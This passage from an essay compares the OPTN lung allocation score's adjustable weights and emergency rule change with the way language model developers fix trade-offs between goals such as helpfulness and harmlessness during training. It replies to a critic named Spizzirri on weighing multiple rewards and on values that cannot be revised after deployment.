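The lung score already keeps predictions separate from weights. Statistical models predict how long each patient will live, and the score applies the weights only afterwards, so OPTN could raise the weight on distance without changing any predictions. A language model is harder to adjust because its developers settle most trade-offs between goals such as accuracy and safety during training. But when weights are easy to change, it is also easier to make a bad change. OPTN's board used an emergency procedure that let it vote before the public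 had commented.

Spizzirri's objection to using several rewards, that someone must still weigh the separate goals later, applies here too. Written principles don't help, because an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't specify which goal takes priority when the two conflict.

That is correct, but postponing the decision can improve it. The policymakers who chose between liver schemes could see how many people would die under each one, which an engineer guessing at weights in advance could not. Adjustable weights also partly answer Spizzirri's main complaint, which is about values that nobody can revise once a system is running. Under OPTN's emergency change, the new weight on distance expires after twelve months unless the board votes to keep or replace it after hearing public comments.
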